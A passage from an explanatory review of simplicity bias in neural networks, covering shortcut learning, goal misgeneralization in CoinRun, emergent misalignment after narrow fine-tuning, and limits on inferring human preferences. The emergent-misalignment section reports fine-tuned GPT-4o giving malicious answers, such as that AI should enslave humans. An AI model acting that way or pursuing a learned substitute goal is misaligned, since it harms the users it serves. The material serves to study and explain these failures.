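P(*f*) ≤ 2 to the power (−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability of drawing the function *f*, K(*f*) is its approximate complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *f*. The bound means that complex functions must be rare, but simple functions can be rare too.

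*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an exception, using concepts defined over five features. One rule makes an object a member if its last two features match. This rule is short, and people learn the three-feature version fairly easily, but it never appeared in 100 million draws. Drawing uniformly from all 4.3 billion concepts would probably have missed it too, so the result shows only that the network is not strongly biased towards this rule. Another exception is "an odd number of features are 1", the kind of rule that people also find hardest. Networks trained on some of its labels could predict the rest worse than chance.

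### Weakening the preference

A network that prefers simple functions might generalize well for some other reason. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, in the version published in 2025, reports an experiment that varies this preference. The network takes seven yes/no features as input and has ten layers of 40 units with an S-shaped response. Drawing its initial parameters from a wider bell curve weakens its preference for simple functions. The main comparison is between standard deviations of 1 and 8.

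With the narrow curve, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of an individual function but doubles the number of functions. These effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity.

A slightly weaker preference for simplicity does not offset the greater number of complex functions. There are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions with a complexity of 100 bits as with 20 bits. If each bit reduced a function's probability by a factor of only 2 to the power 0.8, each 100-bit function would be 2⁶⁴ times less likely than each 20-bit one, but the 100-bit functions together would be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times more likely than the 20-bit ones together. This happens in the network with the wide curve, which mostly produces complex functions even though its simplest ones are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average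 function.

The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 objects until they got every label right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ concepts fit any such training set. For each target, the researchers trained each network from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the network with the stronger simplicity preference made significantly fewer errors. It usually settled on a concept simpler than the target, while the other network settled on a more complex one. On very complex targets, both networks did badly.

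In another test, the researchers trained the networks on 100 objects and discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the network with the stronger preference for simplicity, because it rarely found complex solutions. The other network made more errors as the limit rose.

The same trend appeared with images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs made more errors when their initial parameters were drawn from a wider distribution. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but widening the distribution may also affect learning in other ways. Such wide distributions are also unusual in practice.

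A stronger preference for simplicity does not help with every task. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted CLIP models, which match images with text. They counted a model as simpler if it responded more to coarse features than to fine detail. Simpler models did better on images unlike their training images, but more complex models better resisted small image changes designed to fool them.

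### Parameter volume or gradient descent

Many parameter settings fit any given set of training examples. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that generalize well take up much more of the parameter space than those that generalize badly. If so, any method that finds a setting that fits the examples would probably find one that generalizes. The rival explanation is that gradient descent tends towards unusually good settings. For some simple models, researchers have proved that it favours the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.

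Mingard and colleagues support the first view. They multiplied the measured prior by the probability that a function would fit the training examples. This calculation leaves out gradient descent, yet it predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. They also point out that Gaussian processes, which are equivalent to certain infinitely wide networks, generalize nearly as well as ordinary networks without depending on the details of how gradient descent is set up.

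A more direct test is to draw parameters at random until a network fits every training example, then measure how well it generalizes. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein tried this in 2024 with up to 32 training examples and found that networks trained by gradient descent generalized better. But a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and estimated volumes of parameter space with methods from molecular dynamics, found that typical networks that fit the data often generalized as well as trained ones or better.

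In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each set to +1 or −1. Finding networks that fit hundreds of examples by random guessing would take far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it for all combinations to be visited equally. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

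The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network. "Typical" means the most common accuracy among all settings that fit every training image. Guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Digits, typical | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

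With three images per class, a typical network that fits the training data did much better than chance, but one trained by gradient descent was roughly twice as accurate. Across all three network designs, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600, although for the deeper network on digits it rose from 8 points to 13 between 300 and 600 images.

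Volume therefore seems to explain more of a network's success when there are more examples, while the training method matters most when there are few. However, networks with only two possible values per parameter are unusual, so the exact sizes of these effects may differ in ordinary networks.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the volume effect to the preference for simple functions. Simple functions take up a lot of volume whatever the target is, but they generalize well only if the target is also simple. Volume also connects random guessing to the Occam bound. If one parameter setting in 1,024 computes the target, random guessing needs at most 1,024 tries on average, so the learner in effect chooses from about 1,024 hypotheses. In the Occam bound, this equals a description length of 10 bits.

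### Learning to predict the next item

A language model can also learn a concept from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Its parameters stay fixed during this, so gradient descent plays no part in selecting among the concepts that fit the examples. Any preference among those concepts comes from the model's earlier training or from the network's design.

In *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training a model to predict the next item also trains it to prefer simple explanations. Training minimizes the model's prediction loss, the same logarithmic measure used in Solomonoff's bound. A standard coding method can store each item in a number of bits about equal to the model's loss on that item, so the total loss on a sequence is about the length of the compressed sequence.

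For example, suppose a Bayesian learner is classifying the eight objects with three yes/no features. It gives each concept a prior weight of 1,000 if the concept depends on no features, 100 if it depends on one, 10 if it depends on two and 1 if it depends on all three. The learner predicts the eight labels one at a time, seeing each answer before the next prediction. The probabilities it gives the correct labels multiply to the prior probability of the right concept, so its total loss is −log₂ of that probability.

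| Features the concept needs | Loss, simplicity prior | Loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 bits | 8 bits |
| One | 5.0 bits | 8 bits |
| Two | 8.3 bits | 8 bits |
| Three | 11.6 bits | 8 bits |

More generally, anyone who has the learner can decode the compressed sequence and then run the learner on it to find the rule it arrives at. The compressed sequence therefore describes both the rule and the data. Apart from small corrections,

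K(*h* | learner) + K(*D* | *h*, learner) ≤ total prediction loss

where *h* is the rule, *D* is the data, and the complexities are for someone who already has the learner. These are the two parts of minimum description length. Low total loss requires a rule that is short for that learner and fits the data well. It also requires the learner to find the rule early, because every wrong prediction along the way adds to the loss.

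But a rule that is short in the learner's language may not be short in others. The prior that does best on average matches how often each rule occurs in the training sequences. If all 256 concepts occurred equally often, the simplicity prior in the table would use an average of 11.0 bits per sequence, compared with 8 for equal weights, so training would remove the preference for simple concepts.

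A model trained on human writing should learn to favour the kinds of rule that people write about and follow, many of which are short in human languages. This learned preference can differ from the one built into a network. For instance, "the last two features match" is easy to say in English, but random networks rarely compute it. Language models probably have both preferences, since Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simple sequences in untrained models as well as trained ones.

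### Finding the simplest explanation

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether language models produce the simplest explanation that fits the observations. Its benchmark has more than 2,000 questions about invented worlds, so models cannot rely on remembered facts. In one question, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy.

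A model could also answer with three separate hypotheses, that David is rainy, Brian is rainy and Angela is rainy. This answer meets the standard for "weak accuracy", which requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation, but not for "strong accuracy", which requires the simplest explanation. A third score measures how much each hypothesis explains. The three separate hypotheses explain one observation each, so they score a third as much as the simplest explanation, which explains three observations with one hypothesis.

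With one level of categories and one missing fact, models generally scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Questions with several missing facts were much harder. Adding a second level of categories raised the average number of missing facts only from 3.0 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model in the original comparison except GPT-4o. Questions with four levels had on average 47 stated facts, 20 observations and 6.6 missing facts. All of these models still explained every observation at least 20% of the time, but they rarely found the simplest explanation.

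A later version of the study added two stronger reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4. They often had nearly perfect weak accuracy in the simpler worlds, but their strong accuracy was notably lower and fell faster as the worlds became more complex. Typical mistakes across the models included repeating an observation as a hypothesis, reversing a relation between categories, and adding redundant rules such as "every dropant is rainy". Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar questions raised its strong accuracy by 11 points with one level of categories but only 1.5 points with four.

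Sun and Saparov conclude that the models fall short of human-level parsimony, but they did not give people the same task. They had three annotators choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions, and the scoring method matched the majority's choice 79% of the time. This supports the scoring method but does not show how often people would find the simplest explanation themselves.

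The results also do not show that the models lack a preference for simplicity. A model may give a clumsy explanation because it did not generate a better one. Generating the right rule was also the main difficulty in Parab and colleagues' study of list operations. When a simple rule is easy to spot, models can accept it too quickly, as three models from 2026 did in the number game. Asking models to choose between the two explanations would measure their preference more directly.

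### A language model's proposals and people's preferences

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, separates finding hypotheses from choosing between them. A language model proposes concepts in English, such as "powers of two", from the examples. The method then translates each proposal into a Python program to check it against the examples, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh the proposals.

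Ellis compared two priors. The first used the probability a pretrained language model assigned to the concept's wording. The second converted the wording into 384 numerical features, with weights learned from people's judgements.

In the number game, the system with the second prior closely matched the average judgements of eight people after only 50 to 100 proposals, whereas Tenenbaum's original model considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. Ellis's system matched people's answers much less closely when it expressed its hypotheses in Python instead of English, which suggests that English is closer to the vocabulary people use. When asked directly whether a number belonged, GPT-4 gave answers quite unlike people's.

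Ellis also tested the system on the experiment in which people learned the meaning of "wudsy" from sets of coloured shapes. With 100 proposals for each new set of shapes, the system explained 81% of the variation in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. It fitted people's responses slightly better than a grammar-based learner that took about a billion search steps. Fitting the prior to people was essential for these concepts because the pretrained language model was too sensitive to wording. A concept can have many equivalent descriptions, some of which sound more natural than others.

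The system could also learn concepts that the designers of the grammar had not anticipated. Ellis taught 16 people two concepts that the grammar-based learner could not express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". People learned both quickly, as the system predicted, although it needed four sets of shapes to learn the second concept and people needed three.

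The system can learn from few examples because its language model was trained on a huge amount of human text and its prior comes from people who did similar tasks. It therefore shows how to give a machine human preferences but doesn't explain how people acquire them. It was also limited to concepts that are easy to put into words.

### Learning a single puzzle by compression

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that learns without human text or other puzzles. For each ARC puzzle, it trains a new, randomly initialized network of about 76,000 parameters on only that puzzle's grids, without the answer. The network turns a compact code into the grids, and training minimizes the bits needed for the code plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. The network also fills in the missing grid, which the system uses as its answer.

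CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC and about 35% of the easier training puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. This shows that compression can sometimes recover the intended rule from a few examples without any earlier training. But the network's designers had built in useful assumptions, such as that swapping colours or reflecting the grids should not change the kind of rule. These assumptions help determine which grids have short descriptions, much as the choice of basic operations does for DreamCoder.

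## When the simplest rule that fits is the wrong one

A learner that prefers simple rules will find the intended rule only if no simpler one fits the examples about as well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule based on colour is right for almost every picture and is simpler than one based on shape. The network may therefore learn that white animals are swans, and the error will go unnoticed until it misclassifies a polar bear.

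Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the labels in training but is not what the teacher meant. The person who tried to teach "last element" and got "fourth element" had the same problem. The intended rule may fit the examples only as well as the other rule, or slightly better, so the difference becomes obvious only on new cases.

### One simple feature among many complex ones

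Shah and colleagues built artificial data with numerical features whose simplicity they could specify exactly. One cut-off on a simple feature separated the two classes, while a complex feature needed four because the classes alternated in five bands. Each object had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the objects, which broke its connection with the labels. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither their predictions nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and made no mistakes.

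Images gave a similar result. Each picture showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

In another test, the simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the objects, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted every label. The networks used the simple feature anyway and got about 95% of new cases right. Their preference for simplicity reduced accuracy even on cases from the same source as the training data.

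Because these datasets are artificial, later researchers looked for more general results. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias for small networks and showed that they have it. Chang and colleagues developed their measure of coarse and fine detail partly to avoid relying on such controlled data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

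### When more data change the choice

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses minimum description length to predict when a learner will give up a shortcut. A learner should adopt a feature when it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds, and the saving grows with every example.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 100 bits and is always right.

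| Rule | Bits to describe | Bits per label | Total for 50 examples | Total for 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| Shortcut | 20 | 0.469 | 43.4 | 254.5 |
| Intended rule | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The learner chooses the shortcut at 50 examples and the intended rule at 500, switching at about 171 (80/0.469). If the shortcut were right only 70% of the time, the learner would switch at about 91. If the shortcut were always right, the intended rule would save nothing, and no amount of data of the same kind would make the learner switch.

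This may also explain why Shah and colleagues' networks kept using the less accurate feature. A complex feature saves one bit per label when there is no simple feature, but when there is one, it saves a bit only on the tenth of examples where the simple feature is uninformative. It therefore needs ten times as many examples to save as many bits as its description takes up.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with a network that classified pictures of handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or more. The digits were red or green, and colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. The researchers estimated how long each rule was by training networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and adding up the extra prediction loss until the networks had learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few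 examples.

They then trained networks on all the features together. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. The researchers repeated this with features of varying reliability and complexity, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks shifted gradually.

The test covered only small networks and toy images, because the estimates require training many networks from scratch. The agreement is also less surprising than it may seem, since the lengths are estimated from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature. Still, separate measurements of two features predicted which one a network would favor when the two competed.

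More data can also lead a learner away from the intended rule. In a second version of the task, Marty and colleagues changed 15% of the labels, so that shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also split the images into two groups and reversed the meaning of the colours in the second. A pattern at the edge of each image identified its group, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use this. Group and colour together predicted every label, including the changed ones. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, and switched to the patterns when they had enough examples. Because the preference for simplicity favoured shape, the intended rule, giving the networks less data would have helped them keep to it.

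### Choosing a different bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the best bias for each task by changing the activation function, the operation that each unit in a network applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and contributes to the usual preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues instead allowed the function to take any shape that about 50 points joined by straight lines could form. To search for the best shape, they repeatedly trained a network with the current function, then adjusted the function to improve predictions on held-out examples.

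The search improved image classification very little, and when it started from ReLU, it produced a curve that engineers already use. The new functions clearly helped when networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. On 16 datasets of tables, they closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees, which often work better on tables, by letting the output jump at particular values. These jumps suit a column such as the day of the week. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition that wraps around at a fixed number, a single function learned for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

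Teney and colleagues also used collages of a digit and a photograph. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function shifted the network towards the photograph. But the researchers had found that function using collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they already had examples that separated the two rules. With enough training, the network also returned to relying mainly on the digit.

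### Learning the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent can learn the wrong goal if pursuing that goal would have earned the same reward in training as pursuing the intended one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. This is called goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a different goal. In a later experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023), such an agent got the coin in 59%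 of the new levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of these successes were probably accidental.

"Go right" seems simpler than "get the coin", but Langosco and colleagues did not measure the description length of either. They suggest that an agent may also learn a substitute goal because it gives more frequent feedback. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. After training with few keys, it tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, even when there were twice as many keys as chests. In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it then went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had fitted the training equally well, and neither is obviously simpler.

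### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can learn a rule much broader than the intended one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful or malicious answers, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. With GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

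The training examples included only requests for code, so they fitted both "write insecure code" and "be harmful". The broad effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The answers in the examples were the same, but they no longer suggested that the assistant meant harm. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a similar spread from a narrow stance that developers chose deliberately to a broad ideology.

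Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why a model would learn the broad rule. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. With the penalty, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model could therefore represent the narrow rule, but did not learn it without the penalty.

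They compared the two solutions in three ways:

- They scaled the changes to the model's parameters up and down. The broad solution reached a lower training loss with a smaller overall change.
- They added random noise to the changes. The narrow solution deteriorated faster.
- They removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training. The model went back to the broad one.

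None of these is a measure of description length, although the first two are related to it. A code that assigns higher probability to smaller changes from the original model gives those changes shorter descriptions. A solution that tolerates noise can also be specified less precisely, which takes fewer bits. So the broad solution may well be simpler relative to the original model, but Turner and colleagues did not count the bits. The broad solution also fitted the training data better, so even a learner with no preference for simplicity would have had a reason to choose it.

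In a discussion of the results, a team member suggested that a broad model might fit better because a narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and training penalizes it heavily whenever it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow model gives the expected word a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the other 5%. Its average loss is 0.64 bits, while a broad model that always gives the word a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.51 bits. Another participant objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the team had not yet tested the explanation.

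The broad rule may also be easy to learn because the original model already has a simple way to represent it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in one model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. Similarly, "a differs from b" is a simple rule for a learner that already represents it as a single feature.

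Other evidence on whether the broad solution is generally easier is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate changed during training to look for a narrower solution that fitted equally well. They found none that behaved much better at the same or a lower training loss. But only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned on insecure code in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* consistently became broadly misaligned. In the runs where broad misalignment appeared, the models had first learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so the narrow behaviour was easier in the sense that it was learned sooner.

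Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets. The average effect of fine-tuning ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The two newest models changed least, though the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the results depended on superficial properties of the training data, such as answer length. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of the broad effect an open question, because each proposed explanation is based on different models and data.

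### Separating the rules

The most direct remedy is to add training examples for which the rules give different answers. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the reward's position over a fairly large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner where the reward used to be.

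Turner and colleagues had much less success with this remedy. When they mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even though five sixths of the examples were good. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The remedy may have worked better in CoinRun because "get the coin" is a simple goal, whereas "give bad advice, but only about medicine" is a rule with an exception.

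A teacher also has to think of a shortcut before choosing examples that rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of this work. A second program designs training levels to maximize the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. The intended goal and the shortcut tend to conflict in these levels. The method helps only if the reward function is also correct there.

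Another approach is to learn several different rules. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses unlabelled examples of the new kind to help find different rules that fit the labels, then uses a few labels to choose among them. Training several networks separately and combining their answers is not enough, because Shah and colleagues found that such networks all relied on the same simple feature.

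A learner can also ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent consult a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, which did not seem to represent the coin, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. An agent that has learned only "go right" has no second rule to compare it with, so a coin in the middle of the level gives it no reason to ask.

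## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

CoinRun's designers knew what they wanted the agent to do, but people's wants are much harder to write down. Some researchers therefore propose that a machine should infer what people want from what they do. Many accounts of a person's wants fit the same behaviour, and an obvious way to choose among them is to take the simplest.

This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,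 and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Most IRL methods assume that people choose the best available action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. But people make systematic mistakes. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A method that ignores such mistakes will treat them as preferences. To avoid this, the learner has to infer both a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs.

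Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, concluded that a preference for simplicity would not lead a learner to the right combination of planner and reward function.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose Ana chooses between coffee and water twice a day. She always has coffee in the morning and water in the afternoon. Here are five accounts of her behaviour:

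| Account | Better drink in the morning | Better drink in the afternoon | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Coffee | Water | Takes the better drink |
| Anti-rational | Water | Coffee | Takes the worse drink |
| No preferences | Neither | Neither | Takes coffee in the morning and water in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |
| Habit | Water | Water | Takes coffee in the morning whatever the rewards, and the better drink in the afternoon |
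| Reversed habit | Coffee | Coffee | Takes coffee in the morning whatever the rewards, and the worse drink in the afternoon |

All five accounts predict exactly what Ana does, but how a machine should help her depends on which one is right. It should leave her alone under the rational account, help her give up her morning coffee under the habit account, and persuade her to drink more coffee under the reversed habit account.

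Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose we consider only Ana's morning drink, and her reward function favours coffee, water or neither. A planner specifies whether she drinks coffee or water in each of these three cases, so there are 2³ = 8 planners. For each reward function, four of the eight produce coffee. A learner that gives all the planners equal weight therefore learns nothing about what Ana wants from seeing her drink coffee.

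A machine that guesses a person's preferences wrong could do a lot of harm. Its regret is the difference between the value of the best thing it could have done and the value of what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because its regret under a reward function and its regret under the opposite one add up to the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them must be half that difference or more.

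### Why simplicity does not single out the right account

A learner can usually get around a no-free-lunch theorem by giving more weight to simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and call the rational, anti-rational and no-preference accounts "degenerate". Anyone who can predict Ana's behaviour can construct all three accounts without knowing anything else about her.

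Start with the shortest program that outputs a planner and a reward function that fit a person's behaviour. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the behaviour itself. A few more instructions then produce any of the degenerate accounts:

- For the rational account, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The planner takes the action with the highest reward.
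- For the anti-rational account, put a minus sign in front of those rewards. The planner takes the action with the lowest reward.
- For the no-preference account, set all rewards to 0. The planner produces the person's behaviour whatever the rewards.

The added instructions are the same however complicated the person is. If they take at most *c* bits, then

K(degenerate account) ≤ K(simplest account that fits) + *c*

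For example, if the simplest account of someone takes a million bits and the added instructions take 100, each degenerate account takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

The same reasoning applies to opposite preferences. A program can reverse all the rewards and have the planner reverse them back before using them. This changes the program's length by at most *c* bits, so the habit and reversed habit accounts are about equally simple.

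The argument requires a language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "*c*-reasonable" if none of the constructions adds more than *c* bits, and they leave how low *c* should be to intuition. In most standard programming languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, although someone could design a language in which the right account takes a single bit.

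### Whether the right account is longer

The theorem shows that the degenerate accounts are close to the shortest possible length, but the right account could be shorter still. If it were the simplest way to generate the behaviour, the degenerate accounts would probably be a little longer, because they would need the extra instructions. Even a 20-bit difference would give the right account about a million times their weight. Similar constructions exist in physics, where a "law" could list everything that happens, but physicists still prefer simple theories.

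Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that any account people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people disagree about this between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier judgements. Finally, people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for producing such an account.

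The conjecture depends on how much information it takes, beyond a full description of behaviour, to say which actions are mistakes. The complexity of people's biases does not support the conjecture by itself, because a full description of behaviour already includes their effects. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. If identifying the mistakes takes 500 bits on top of the behaviour, the right account will be roughly 500 bits longer than the rational one, in which there are no mistakes.

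The conjecture would fail if a short program could work out the mistakes from the simplest description of the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, and people's disagreements about rationality make it doubtful that one exists, but they don't prove that none does. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, one reviewer objected that the paper had not justified this assumption and that the constant might be large, but later found the explanation of the assumption convincing.

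Even if the right account were the simplest, its reverse would be at most *c* bits longer. The learner's conclusion about whether Ana wants less coffee or more would then depend on how many bits the language needs to express a double reversal.

### Why more observation does not help

More examples can usually separate hypotheses that fit the data so far. For instance, a list of five numbers separates "fourth element" from "last element". But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so all the remaining accounts make the same predictions and Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If the habit account starts with a thousandth of the rational account's weight, that ratio will stay the same however long the machine watches Ana.

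*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this with a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter that no experiment could distinguish them. The choice between theories of a person's preferences does matter, because a machine will act on it. A commenter on the post gives the example of heroin. People who try it tend to want more, so a machine might infer that everyone wants heroin and that those who avoid it are making a mistake.

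*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats people as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what they will do. A machine that is supposed to help people has to work out which desires to satisfy, and the simplest way to predict their behaviour may not be enough for that.

### Assuming how people choose

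The usual way out is to assume a particular planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action increases with its reward:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. Suppose Ana now has coffee on 80% of mornings and water on the rest. If β is 1, the reward for coffee must be higher than the reward for water by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If β is 2, the difference is 0.69. If β is −1, Ana tends to choose the worse drink, and the reward for water is higher by 1.39. The learner must therefore assume that β is positive to infer from her choices that she prefers coffee.

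*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that in some competitive games, a learner can infer both the players' rewards and how rational they are. The learner must know the overall scale of the rewards and the form the players' rationality takes, and the players must not be choosing completely at random.

When choices affect later options, some ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies the reward function only up to a "potential". A potential assigns any number to each state, which is added to the reward when the person arrives there and subtracted when the person leaves. Apart from an adjustment for discounting, these amounts cancel out along the way, so the person's best course of action stays the same. But a reward function that worked in one environment may lead to the wrong actions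 in another. More observation can reduce this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity between planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that data from several environments reduce it.

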